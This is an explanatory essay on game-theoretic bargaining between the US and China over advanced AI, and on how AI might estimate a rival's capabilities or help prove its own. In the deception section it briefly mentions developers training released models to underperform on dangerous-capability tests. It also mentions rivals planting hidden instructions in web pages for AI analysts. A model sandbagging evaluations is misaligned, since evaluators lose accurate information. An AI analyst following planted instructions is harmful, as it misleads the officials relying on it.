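# Could AI help rival states bargain over advanced AI?

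## Why do states miss bargains that both would prefer?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Each could try to hold the other back by cutting off its supply of chips, sabotaging its projects or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres, but each would suffer losses of its own by doing so. Political scientists treat such disputes as bargaining problems, in which two sides want the same thing, fighting over it would hurt both, and some way of sharing it would leave both better off than fighting. A bargaining failure occurs when the two sides end up in a war, a campaign of sabotage or an unrestrained race even though both would have preferred an available agreement.

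AI might also help prevent such failures, for example by estimating a rival's strength or carrying proposals between governments that distrust each other. Whether this would help depends on why agreements fail. A better estimate of a rival's strength is little use if the obstacle is that nobody believes the rival will keep its word.

### The puzzle of costly wars

Work on this question usually starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. It asks whether two states could end up at war even if each acted as a single, rational decision-maker that took the costs into account. Costly wars might also recur because leaders are irrational, or because they collect the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon set these two explanations aside but did not dismiss them, and he thought the second very important in practice.

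Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal beforehand. Once a war is over, both can see that they would have done better to accept the same outcome without fighting, and they know before it begins that this will be so. Many historians would say that leaders wanted many or most of the wars they fought because they judged the gamble worthwhile. Fearon objects that this explains why a state might prefer war to doing nothing, but not why it preferred war to a settlement.

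Several familiar accounts of war don't adequately explain why states miss bargains that both would prefer. Anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that could stop them from using force, explains why war is possible but not why states choose it over a less destructive option. Fear of a rising rival also leaves this unexplained. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has a reason to offer the declining state concessions, and the fear alone doesn't explain why it fails to do so.

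Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs each side c. (Fearon's model lets the costs differ, but equal costs keep the arithmetic simple.) War is then worth p − c to A on average, and 1 − p − c to B. If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers the settlement when x is more than p − c. B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c, which means x is less than p + c. Both states therefore prefer to settle if A's share is between p − c and p + c, which is called the bargaining range.

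With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. Both sides would therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, for example, each would be 0.1 better off than at war. The range is 2c wide whatever the balance of power. If A were stronger, with p = 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, so B would have to give up far more but should still prefer a deal in that range to war.

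This result assumes that both sides know p, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, that they can divide the prize finely enough to reach a split inside the range, and that any agreement will hold. Risk aversion makes a bargain easier to reach, since a cautious state will concede something extra to avoid the gamble. Fearon's three explanations for war each involve the failure of one of the other three assumptions.

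### Private information

States can miss a bargain because they disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, it will insist on at least 0.65 of the prize. If B puts A's chance at 0.5, it will concede at most 0.6. Both positions are reasonable given what each side believes, but no share satisfies both. In general, this happens when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than 2c.

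Fearon argues that if two rational governments disagree, it must be because they know different things. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, such as how well its weapons work or how much its leaders are willing to lose. But this doesn't explain why the better-informed side doesn't tell the other what it knows, when doing so could avert a wasteful war.

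Suppose B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to A, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A knows its own strength, but B knows only that there is a 70% chance that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and a 30% chance that A would win with probability 0.9. The weaker A would accept any offer of at least 0.5, and the stronger A any offer of at least 0.8, because those are the payoffs they would expect from fighting.

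| B's offer to A | Weaker A (p = 0.6) | Stronger A (p = 0.9) | B's average return | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | refuses | refuses | 0.21 | 100% |
| 0.5 | accepts | refuses | 0.35 | 30% |
| 0.8 | accepts | accepts | 0.20 | 0% |

If B offers 0.5, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.5. A strong A goes to war, from which B expects 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0. Since A is weak with probability 0.7, B gets 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average. If B offers 0.8, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 0.2. Any offer in between would give a weak A more than it needs to accept, and a strong A would still reject it. So B offers 0.5, and war follows 30% of the time.

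Neither state has made a mistake. B knowingly makes a risky offer to get better terms, a choice that theorists call the risk-return trade-off. The war is still a bargaining failure, because fighting the stronger A leaves A with 0.8 and B with 0, while a peaceful split would have given A 0.9 and B 0.1.

In this example, B gambles on the low offer unless it thinks the chance of facing the stronger A is above 60%. That threshold falls as war becomes more damaging. If B puts the chance at 30%, it plays safe only if war would do each side damage worth more than 0.35 of the prize. This is somewhat reassuring when the alternative to a deal is nuclear war, but less so when it is sabotage, cyberattacks or a contest of export controls. These do much less damage, so a hard bargain looks like a better bet.

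Suppose that A is strong and says so. B has no reason to believe it, because a weak A would say the same thing. A weak A has an incentive to misrepresent its strength, since its share would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 if B believed the claim. Soviet planners reportedly flew the same warplanes over a parade more than once so that foreign observers would overestimate the size of the fleet. Fearon concludes that, with incentives like these, rational leaders may have no way to make their power or resolve clear without running a real risk of war. The same problem arises if B knows the odds but not how much A minds the costs of war, since a state that minds them less will hold out for more.

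If B knew whether A was weak or strong, it would offer 0.5 to a weak A and 0.8 to a strong one. There would be no wars, and B's average return would rise from 0.35 to 0.41. The extra 0.06 is the 30% chance of war multiplied by the 0.2 that a war destroys. In this set-up B gets all of it. A still receives 0.5 if weak and 0.8 if strong, so it has nothing to gain from helping B find out. This depends on B making the only offer, and with more back-and-forth A would probably get some of the gain. Still, it is a reason not to assume that both sides will welcome a tool that makes their strength easier to judge.

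### Promises that will not hold, and prizes that will not split

Two states can know everything about each other and still fail to agree. One reason is a commitment problem, in which an agreement both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. For example, a rising state might try to buy off its declining rival with generous terms for the next twenty years. But in ten years it will be stronger and able to demand more, and no court or police force will hold it to the old terms. The declining state can see this coming and may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better. More honesty would not solve the problem, since the rising state may sincerely mean its promise when it makes it. Fearon argues that a preventive attack results from the rising state's inability to bind its future self, not from its growth in power alone. He traces some pre-emptive wars, and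 some wars over strategically important territory, to the same inability.

Fearon's remaining explanation is the indivisible stake, a prize that the sides cannot split into shares both would accept. His examples are abortion in domestic politics and which prince sits on the throne of Spain. If the only possible outcomes are all or nothing, both may fall outside the bargaining range. He finds this explanation logically sound but not very convincing. States usually quarrel over several things at once, so one can take the throne and compensate the other with money or territory. They could also take turns or draw lots. Where states really cannot divide a stake, he suspects that the cause is domestic politics and similar pressures rather than the nature of the stake.

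### The same causes in a race for advanced AI

Advanced AI looks like a hard case for at least two of the three.

Much of what matters about a country's AI is private information. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and its size and power supply give some idea of its computing capacity, but photographs cannot show which algorithms run inside it or what the resulting models can do. Public releases help only while developers release their best models soon after building them. A government with spies in its rival's leading project would know much more, but without them it has to guess, and its rival has reasons to mislead it. A country that is behind may want to exaggerate its capabilities to win concessions, while a leader may want to understate them so that its rival leaves it alone.

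The commitment problem is probably worse. Some people expect that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state could constrain it. That lead might come from economic growth that far outpaced everyone else's, new kinds of weapons, or a way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. The leading state could offer to share the resulting wealth and respect its rival's independence if the rival left the project alone. Both might much prefer this to a war between nuclear powers. But the leader would make the promise while it was still vulnerable and have to keep it when it no longer was. The prospect of losing trade and allies, which normally helps deter states from breaking treaties, would matter little to a state that needed neither.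 The rival may therefore see a case for a preventive attack, made now because it expects to be weaker later, even though it fears the use of superintelligence against it rather than superintelligence itself.

This argument depends on its assumption about the lead. If a follower could catch up within months, or if its nuclear deterrent would survive, the leader would still be exposed to retaliation and its promises would remain partly credible. Nobody knows how large a lead would have to be to end that exposure, or whether such a lead is possible. Because both sides share this uncertainty, spying on the rival will not resolve it.

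The two problems also interact, because better information can expose a commitment problem. In the worked case above, B's learning the truth about A prevented every war. But if B learned that A was a year from gaining a lead it could never credibly promise not to abuse, that could give B a reason to strike.

Indivisibility is the weakest of the three explanations here too, though it may still apply. Only one state can be first to develop advanced AI, but both can share the medicines, income and security guarantees that might come from being first, and those benefits are arguably what they want.

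### When the race itself is the failure

A race can be a bargaining failure even if it never leads to war. Let p be the chance that A comes out ahead, and let c be what each side loses by racing, through spending, skipped safety testing and a higher risk of an accident that hurts both. If those losses are real, the same algebra gives a range of agreements that both sides would prefer to an all-out race. For instance, A and B might cap the size of their largest training runs on terms that left A somewhat ahead.

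Two governments can sincerely want a slower race and still fail to get one because each holds out for the terms that suit it. State A, which is ahead, would like to freeze its lead, while state B would like to slow down only once it has caught up.

States also have to want a bargain. At the White House summit in September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may put a low value on c, which would make the bargaining range narrow and easy to miss. Or he may have been overstating his reluctance to get better terms. The difficulty of telling these apart from outside is another example of the private-information problem.

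Analysts at the research organisation RAND, among others, have modelled the AI race differently, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side either races or holds back. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better move whatever the other side does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

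A standard prisoner's dilemma also ends in one outcome when both sides would prefer another, but for a different reason. Each player knows all the payoffs and races anyway. They have no terms to negotiate, because there is only one cooperative outcome. The only difficulty is enforcing it, so the game is a pure commitment problem. In Fearon's framework, there are many possible agreements, and the sides disagree about which to choose. They may miss all of them because they hide information from each other.

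If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, AI could help mainly with verification, which means checking that a party is keeping to an agreement. Even excellent forecasting or mediation would add little. Suppose the two sides play the game above every year, value each year's result at 0.8 times the previous year's, and go back to racing for good once one catches the other cheating. A side then gains nothing by cheating if it stays hidden for four years, but gains slightly if it stays hidden for five. Faster detection therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. But this calculation assumes a long future in which to punish the cheat, which won't exist if a few years of secret racing are enough to win outright. The prisoner's dilemma is a good model of whether the two sides would keep to a given agreement, but a poor model of how they would arrive at one.

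### US-China talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but their agreements so far contain little. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that officials had held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

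The Washington summit produced a more formal arrangement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet issued late on 25 September, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the dialogue is about machines that surpass humans. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The Chinese version calls it the AI Dialogue and places the next exchange "in" November, while the American one has "by" November. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the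 channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. It is not clear whether a November session of the dialogue took place. The leaders met on 19 November, but neither the Chinese account of that meeting nor the report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions one.

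Those two accounts also differ on what the leaders agreed. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for better communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention military AI. The two statements are compatible, but the American one is much more specific. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

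In Fearon's terms, these measures address the easiest part of the problem. An incident channel is useful when both sides want the truth known, for example when one side has an accident that the other might mistake for an attack. It helps much less when one side wants to keep the other uncertain. Swapping test methods shows how a country tests its models, but not how well they score. The military pledge has no announced means of verification.

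Meanwhile, the US and China are bargaining over power in the open. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind". He may be right, but an American official would have reason to say so even if it were false. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, that promise expires when either man leaves power, which makes it roughly an example of a commitment problem.

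### Four roles for an AI system

None of these reports mentions an AI system playing any part in the talks. If governments wanted to use one, it could do four fairly distinct things.

An AI analyst estimates a rival's capabilities or forecasts events, for one side or for both. In the worked case, it would change B's belief that A is strong with probability 0.3. A perfect analyst would remove the risk of war in that case, while a good but imperfect one would change the odds on which B gambles. If the analyst reports only to B, A may still believe something else and may not accept an offer based on an estimate it has never seen.

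An AI adviser helps a human who still does the negotiating. It might work out the risk of each offer, as in the table above, or notice that the other side cares more about chip imports than about inspections and suggest a trade. Most of its value would come from correcting human error. Fearon's theory deliberately excludes such error by assuming that states are rational, so an adviser could be very useful in practice without addressing any of his three causes.

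An AI delegate goes further and negotiates on behalf of one side. It could go through far more proposals than a team of diplomats, and a state might conceivably let its rival inspect the delegate's instructions to show that it is not bluffing. But the rival could not tell from those instructions whether the state will honour the result.

An AI intermediary serves both sides. It receives private information from each and proposes terms without disclosing it, so neither has to show weakness to the other to find out whether a deal exists. This is the most ambitious of the AI roles for dealing with private information, but the familiar incentive to lie can remain. If a weak A would get 0.8 instead of 0.5 by telling the intermediary that it is strong, A has the same reason to lie to the intermediary as it had to lie to B.

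## Can AI analysis show how far a rival's AI has come?

A large AI programme is hard to hide completely because it needs chips, buildings, electricity and skilled staff, all of which leave traces that an outsider can look for. An AI system could go through those traces faster than a team of people. Its estimate of the rival's progress would be less accurate if much of that progress came from work that leaves no trace outside the building.

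### What shows from outside

Estimates of a rival's AI progress usually start with its chips. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips could do as much computing as two million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, so counting each TPU as one H100 would understate their computing power by a factor of 2.5. China's stock is harder to count because Chinese companies use a mix of domestic chips, imported chips and chips rented in other countries.

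A site's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with a 150-megawatt connection can run at most about 100,000 chips. An analyst can also read the rival's research papers, which show what its scientists were doing some months ago and were willing to publish, and its job adverts, which show what it wants to do next. Most usefully, the analyst can test any model the rival releases.

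Outsiders cannot see a developer's algorithms, its unreleased models or how it divides its computing power. A data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies, and proposes that they publish, among other things, how they allocate their computing. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 put online within hours of the charts' release. Before the charts came out, an outsider testing Anthropic's public models could not have measured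 that jump.

### How far out an estimate can be

Suppose satellite photographs and shipping records suggest that a rival has a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. The analyst assumes that the rival uses the whole site to train one model for 100 days. It also assumes that the chips manage 40% of their theoretical speed, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training run comes to

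100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

Observers can estimate only the number and type of chips from visible evidence. If a rival ran 80,000 chips at 30% utilization for 60 days, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If it ran 120,000 chips at 50% for 150 days, the total would be 7.8 × 10^26, more than six times as much.

This still leaves out how much the rival gets from each operation. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models and tests from different years on a single scale, and its results suggest that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If the analyst assumes that the rival is using last year's methods when it has this year's, the run of 3.5 × 10^26 operations will achieve what the analyst would expect from 2.1 × 10^27. Researchers call this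 adjusted figure effective compute. This error and the earlier ones together give a range from 1.2 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^27, a nearly fortyfold spread. The analyst could equally make the opposite mistake and assume that the rival's methods are a year newer than they are.

Miscounting a rival's chips by a fifth therefore matters much less than missing a year of progress in its algorithms. By the same arithmetic, a country with a sixth of its rival's computing power would match that rival if its methods were a year ahead.

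Adding up all the operations can also mislead because some training adds much more ability per operation. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further by trial and error on problems, and the later stage can be the more efficient one. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-4o's text-prediction stage. That training would barely show in a total, yet it made a large difference to what the model could do. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on regulation, had already warned that computing is an imperfect proxy for risk. It did count outside verification among the measure's advantages, but its example was a cloud company checking how much its own customers use, which a foreign government can't see.

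### Which parts AI can speed up

AI can collect much of the evidence. An image model can compare pictures of every industrial site in a country from week to week and pick out new substations or cooling equipment. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues similarly applied machine learning to satellite images in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

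Data centres stay in one place, but many look like warehouses, and a search for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial sites, of which 20 are undeclared data centres. A system that detects 95% of the data centres and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites would find 19 data centres and raise about 100 false alarms. That would leave about 119 sites to check instead of 10,000.

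Language models can translate procurement notices, planning applications and job adverts, and then link them, for example by finding the same company behind a land lease and an order for transformers. They probably save the most labour on this work, but few measurements of their accuracy at it have been published, at least outside intelligence agencies. Linking is arguably riskier than translation, because a linguist can check a doubtful sentence against the original, but if the system confuses two companies with similar names, the mistake carries into every later step.

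The evidence on forecasting is better but goes out of date quickly. In 2024, skilled human forecasters beat the best language models on *ForecastBench*, a test by Karger and colleagues of questions about future events. Models have improved a great deal since. But a good record on elections or prices may not carry over to secret programmes, where forecasters seldom find out whether they were right.

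Outsiders are best at testing released models. They can put the same questions to US and Chinese models, repeat the test and calculate a margin of error. AI agents can now do much of the running and grading. Most estimates of the US-China gap come from such tests.

### How far behind is China?

These estimates mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. They also serve as estimates of the US-China gap because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

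In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a public closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. For cybersecurity alone, it put the lag at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions, but 8–10 months on those with private questions.

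| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | general index, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private tests | 8–10 months |

Models score higher on public tests than on private ones, probably because developers train on material that resembles the public tests, whether or not they mean to. Easy tests also hide gaps between models, since every good model scores near the top. In December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on an average of four benchmarks that the research firm SemiAnalysis compiled, but OpenAI had already released o1, which was much better at reasoning.

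Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how much the choice of test matters. By Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind at launch. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking abilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their work, which included a test of whether a model given a software flaw can build a working attack from it. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

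CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the result. But the British institute took part, and Moonshot released K3's weights a few days later, so anyone who doubted the result could test the model themselves. The result is therefore stronger evidence than Moonshot's claim or an American official's remark that China is years behind.

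None of these figures measures the gap between each country's best models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold their models back two months longer than Moonshot does, the real lag would be about five months instead of three, and if Moonshot waits two months longer, it would be about one month.

The measured lag also grows by a day for each day without a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, though the model had not changed.

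### Two checks on what outsiders know

Outsiders seldom learn whether their estimates were right. Two disclosures in late 2026 gave them a partial answer.

The first concerned computing power. In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave the company's record of how well its models predict text, in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. At almost the same time another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people often overestimate the computing used to train Anthropic's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to 机器之心's report on his post. An analyst who correctly counted 100,000 chips but assumed they were used for a single huge training run, as in the example above, would have overestimated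 the computing by a factor of more than three.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong called this really bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. The objection is fair, but outside analysts still have the same problem, because they cannot tell which models are the exceptions.

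The other disclosure concerned how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, placed staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. The rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's own index of ability, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

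Outsiders had mostly guessed lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by about 1.2 times. METR's figure covers every cause of the acceleration, but METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, so most of the difference remains. The public evidence was also ambiguous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models rule out that reading.

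Even careful public statements could mislead. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as large but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold in a private version and added that a higher figure was plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. An AI analyst that had read all of Anthropic's public statements would probably have missed this.

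Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) get its main conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which a government in Beijing might not be willing to do. Whether a developer could prove such things without revealing its secrets is a separate problem. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant, and a spy with the same files would have been uncertain too.

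METR was also invited, and a rival state's analysts would not be. Official talks might give them a little of the information METR got. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying in July 2026 that talking to Chinese officials is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She added that it helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

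### Deception and borrowed assumptions

A rival that knows it is being watched will try to shape what observers see. Some evidence is much easier to fake than the rest. A false job advert costs almost nothing, but a fake 150-megawatt data centre has to draw roughly 150 megawatts to fool a heat sensor. Analysts should therefore give more weight to power use and construction than to announcements. Hiding real work is easier than faking evidence, though, because a developer can spread the work over many ordinary-looking sites or rent computing abroad.

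Released models can mislead as well. A developer might withhold its best model, or train the public one to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. If the weights are public, testers can retrain the model to bring out those skills, but they can't do this with a closed model unless its developer lets them.

AI analysts also give a rival new ways to deceive. Because they read so much, a rival could plant false documents in bulk or hide instructions to the AI in web pages that no person is likely to read. A rival that can get the same model can test the deception on it until it works.

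AI analysis can also be wrong even when the rival deceives no one. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies assumed that Iraq had kept its weapons programmes, and they interpreted ambiguous evidence, such as its purchases of aluminium tubes, in light of that assumption. An AI system that learns from an agency's past reports may pick up the agency's assumptions and repeat them in what looks like a new assessment.

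The danger is greatest when analysts mistake repeated reports for independent confirmation. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a rival has a secret training cluster, then receives five reports that it does, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the sources are independent, the odds rise to (0.7 / 0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If all five reports repeat one original, the probability is only 70%. Five copies of the same AI model reading the same files are much closer to the second case. Agencies could reduce the risk by tracing each claim to its origin and by using models from different developers, though those models may share training data and so make some of the same mistakes.

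### How accurate is accurate enough?

In the earlier bargaining example, state B thought there was a 30% chance that state A was strong, and gambled on a low offer. B would have made the safe, higher offer only if it had put that chance above 60%.

Now give B an AI analyst that reports "strong" or "weak" and is right 75% of the time, whether A is strong or weak. After a report of "strong", B should raise its estimate from 30% to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175), or about 56%. That is still below 60%, so B makes the low offer and the risk of war remains 30%. If the analyst is right 80% of the time, the same report raises B's estimate to 63%, and B makes the safe offer. War then happens only when A is strong and the analyst reports "weak", which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. In this example, the analyst reduces the risk of war only once its accuracy passes about 78%.

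B's average return rises only from 0.35 to about 0.356, because it now offers a weak A too much whenever the analyst mistakes it for a strong one. Most of the gain from avoiding war goes to the weak A, so it has good reason to try to fool the analyst. If it succeeds often enough, B will stop believing reports of strength and go back to the low offer.

AI analysis can probably reduce a government's uncertainty about a rival's chips and released models. It will reveal less about algorithms and unreleased models, at least without inside access, and these may matter most in a close race. It also cannot measure how much the rival's leaders would sacrifice to stay ahead.

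## Can a state prove what its AI can do without giving it away?

A state can try to show its rival how good its AI is, rather than wait for the rival's analysts to work it out. But evidence strong enough to change the rival's mind may also help the rival copy the technology, defend against it or destroy it.

### Claims and demonstrations

In the bargaining example, state B starts with a 30% belief that state A is strong, and makes the safe, higher offer only if that belief rises above 60%. A can't raise it by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would announce the same thing. A test would raise it if a weak A usually failed. Suppose a strong A always passes and a weak A passes with probability f. After a pass, B's belief that A is strong should be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f), which is above 60% as long as f is below about 0.29. So the test can be fairly crude. B would still make the safe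 offer after a pass even if a weak A passed one time in four.

The obvious way to prove a military capability is to demonstrate it, but some capabilities may stop working once the enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a way of disabling enemy missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. If a state merely claims to have such a method, the enemy will probably not believe it.

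States sometimes reveal secrets of this kind. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that they are more likely to do so when they could replace the capability and when the rival might struggle to counter it. Long illustrated this on a podcast from the journal International Security (2021) with the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States a warning of war that it could hardly get any other way, and American officials thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness that made it possible, so they kept the tracking secret. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and they moved their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the capability, and they talked about it openly in Congress because they had come to believe that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines, even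 if they knew they had to.

Many of the AI capabilities a state might want to demonstrate are more like the software flaw. If A's model has found a way into B's power grid, the most convincing proof also shows B what to repair. Other AI capabilities are hard to counter but easy to copy. *Correspondence: Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, refers to this risk of copying in its title. Sometimes a rival can copy a capability after learning little more than that the method works. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1 when it released a preview in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model about four months later.

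In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the same problem in markets. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no reason to pay for it. Patents partly solve this for inventors, but a state cannot sue its rival for infringement.

One option is for a state to show what a capability does but hide how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft existed while feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that shows it can hit ships from a certain distance but keeps the missile's technical data secret.

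AI may suit this approach better than most weapons do, because many of its outputs are hard to produce and easy to check. The mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Fior used the same approach in 1535, when each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, which involved cubic equations, and anyone could check his answers without learning his method. B could likewise set problems for A's model, but B still wouldn't know whether one model had solved them in an hour or a large team of experts had worked on them for a week.

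### What inspectors learn by accident

Arms control runs into the same difficulty. An arms race costs both sides money, so both should prefer an agreed limit enforced by inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such agreements are unusual because inspections good enough to catch cheating may also show the other side how to win a war. The paper rejects fear of secret cheating as the explanation, because a state can always let the inspectors in.

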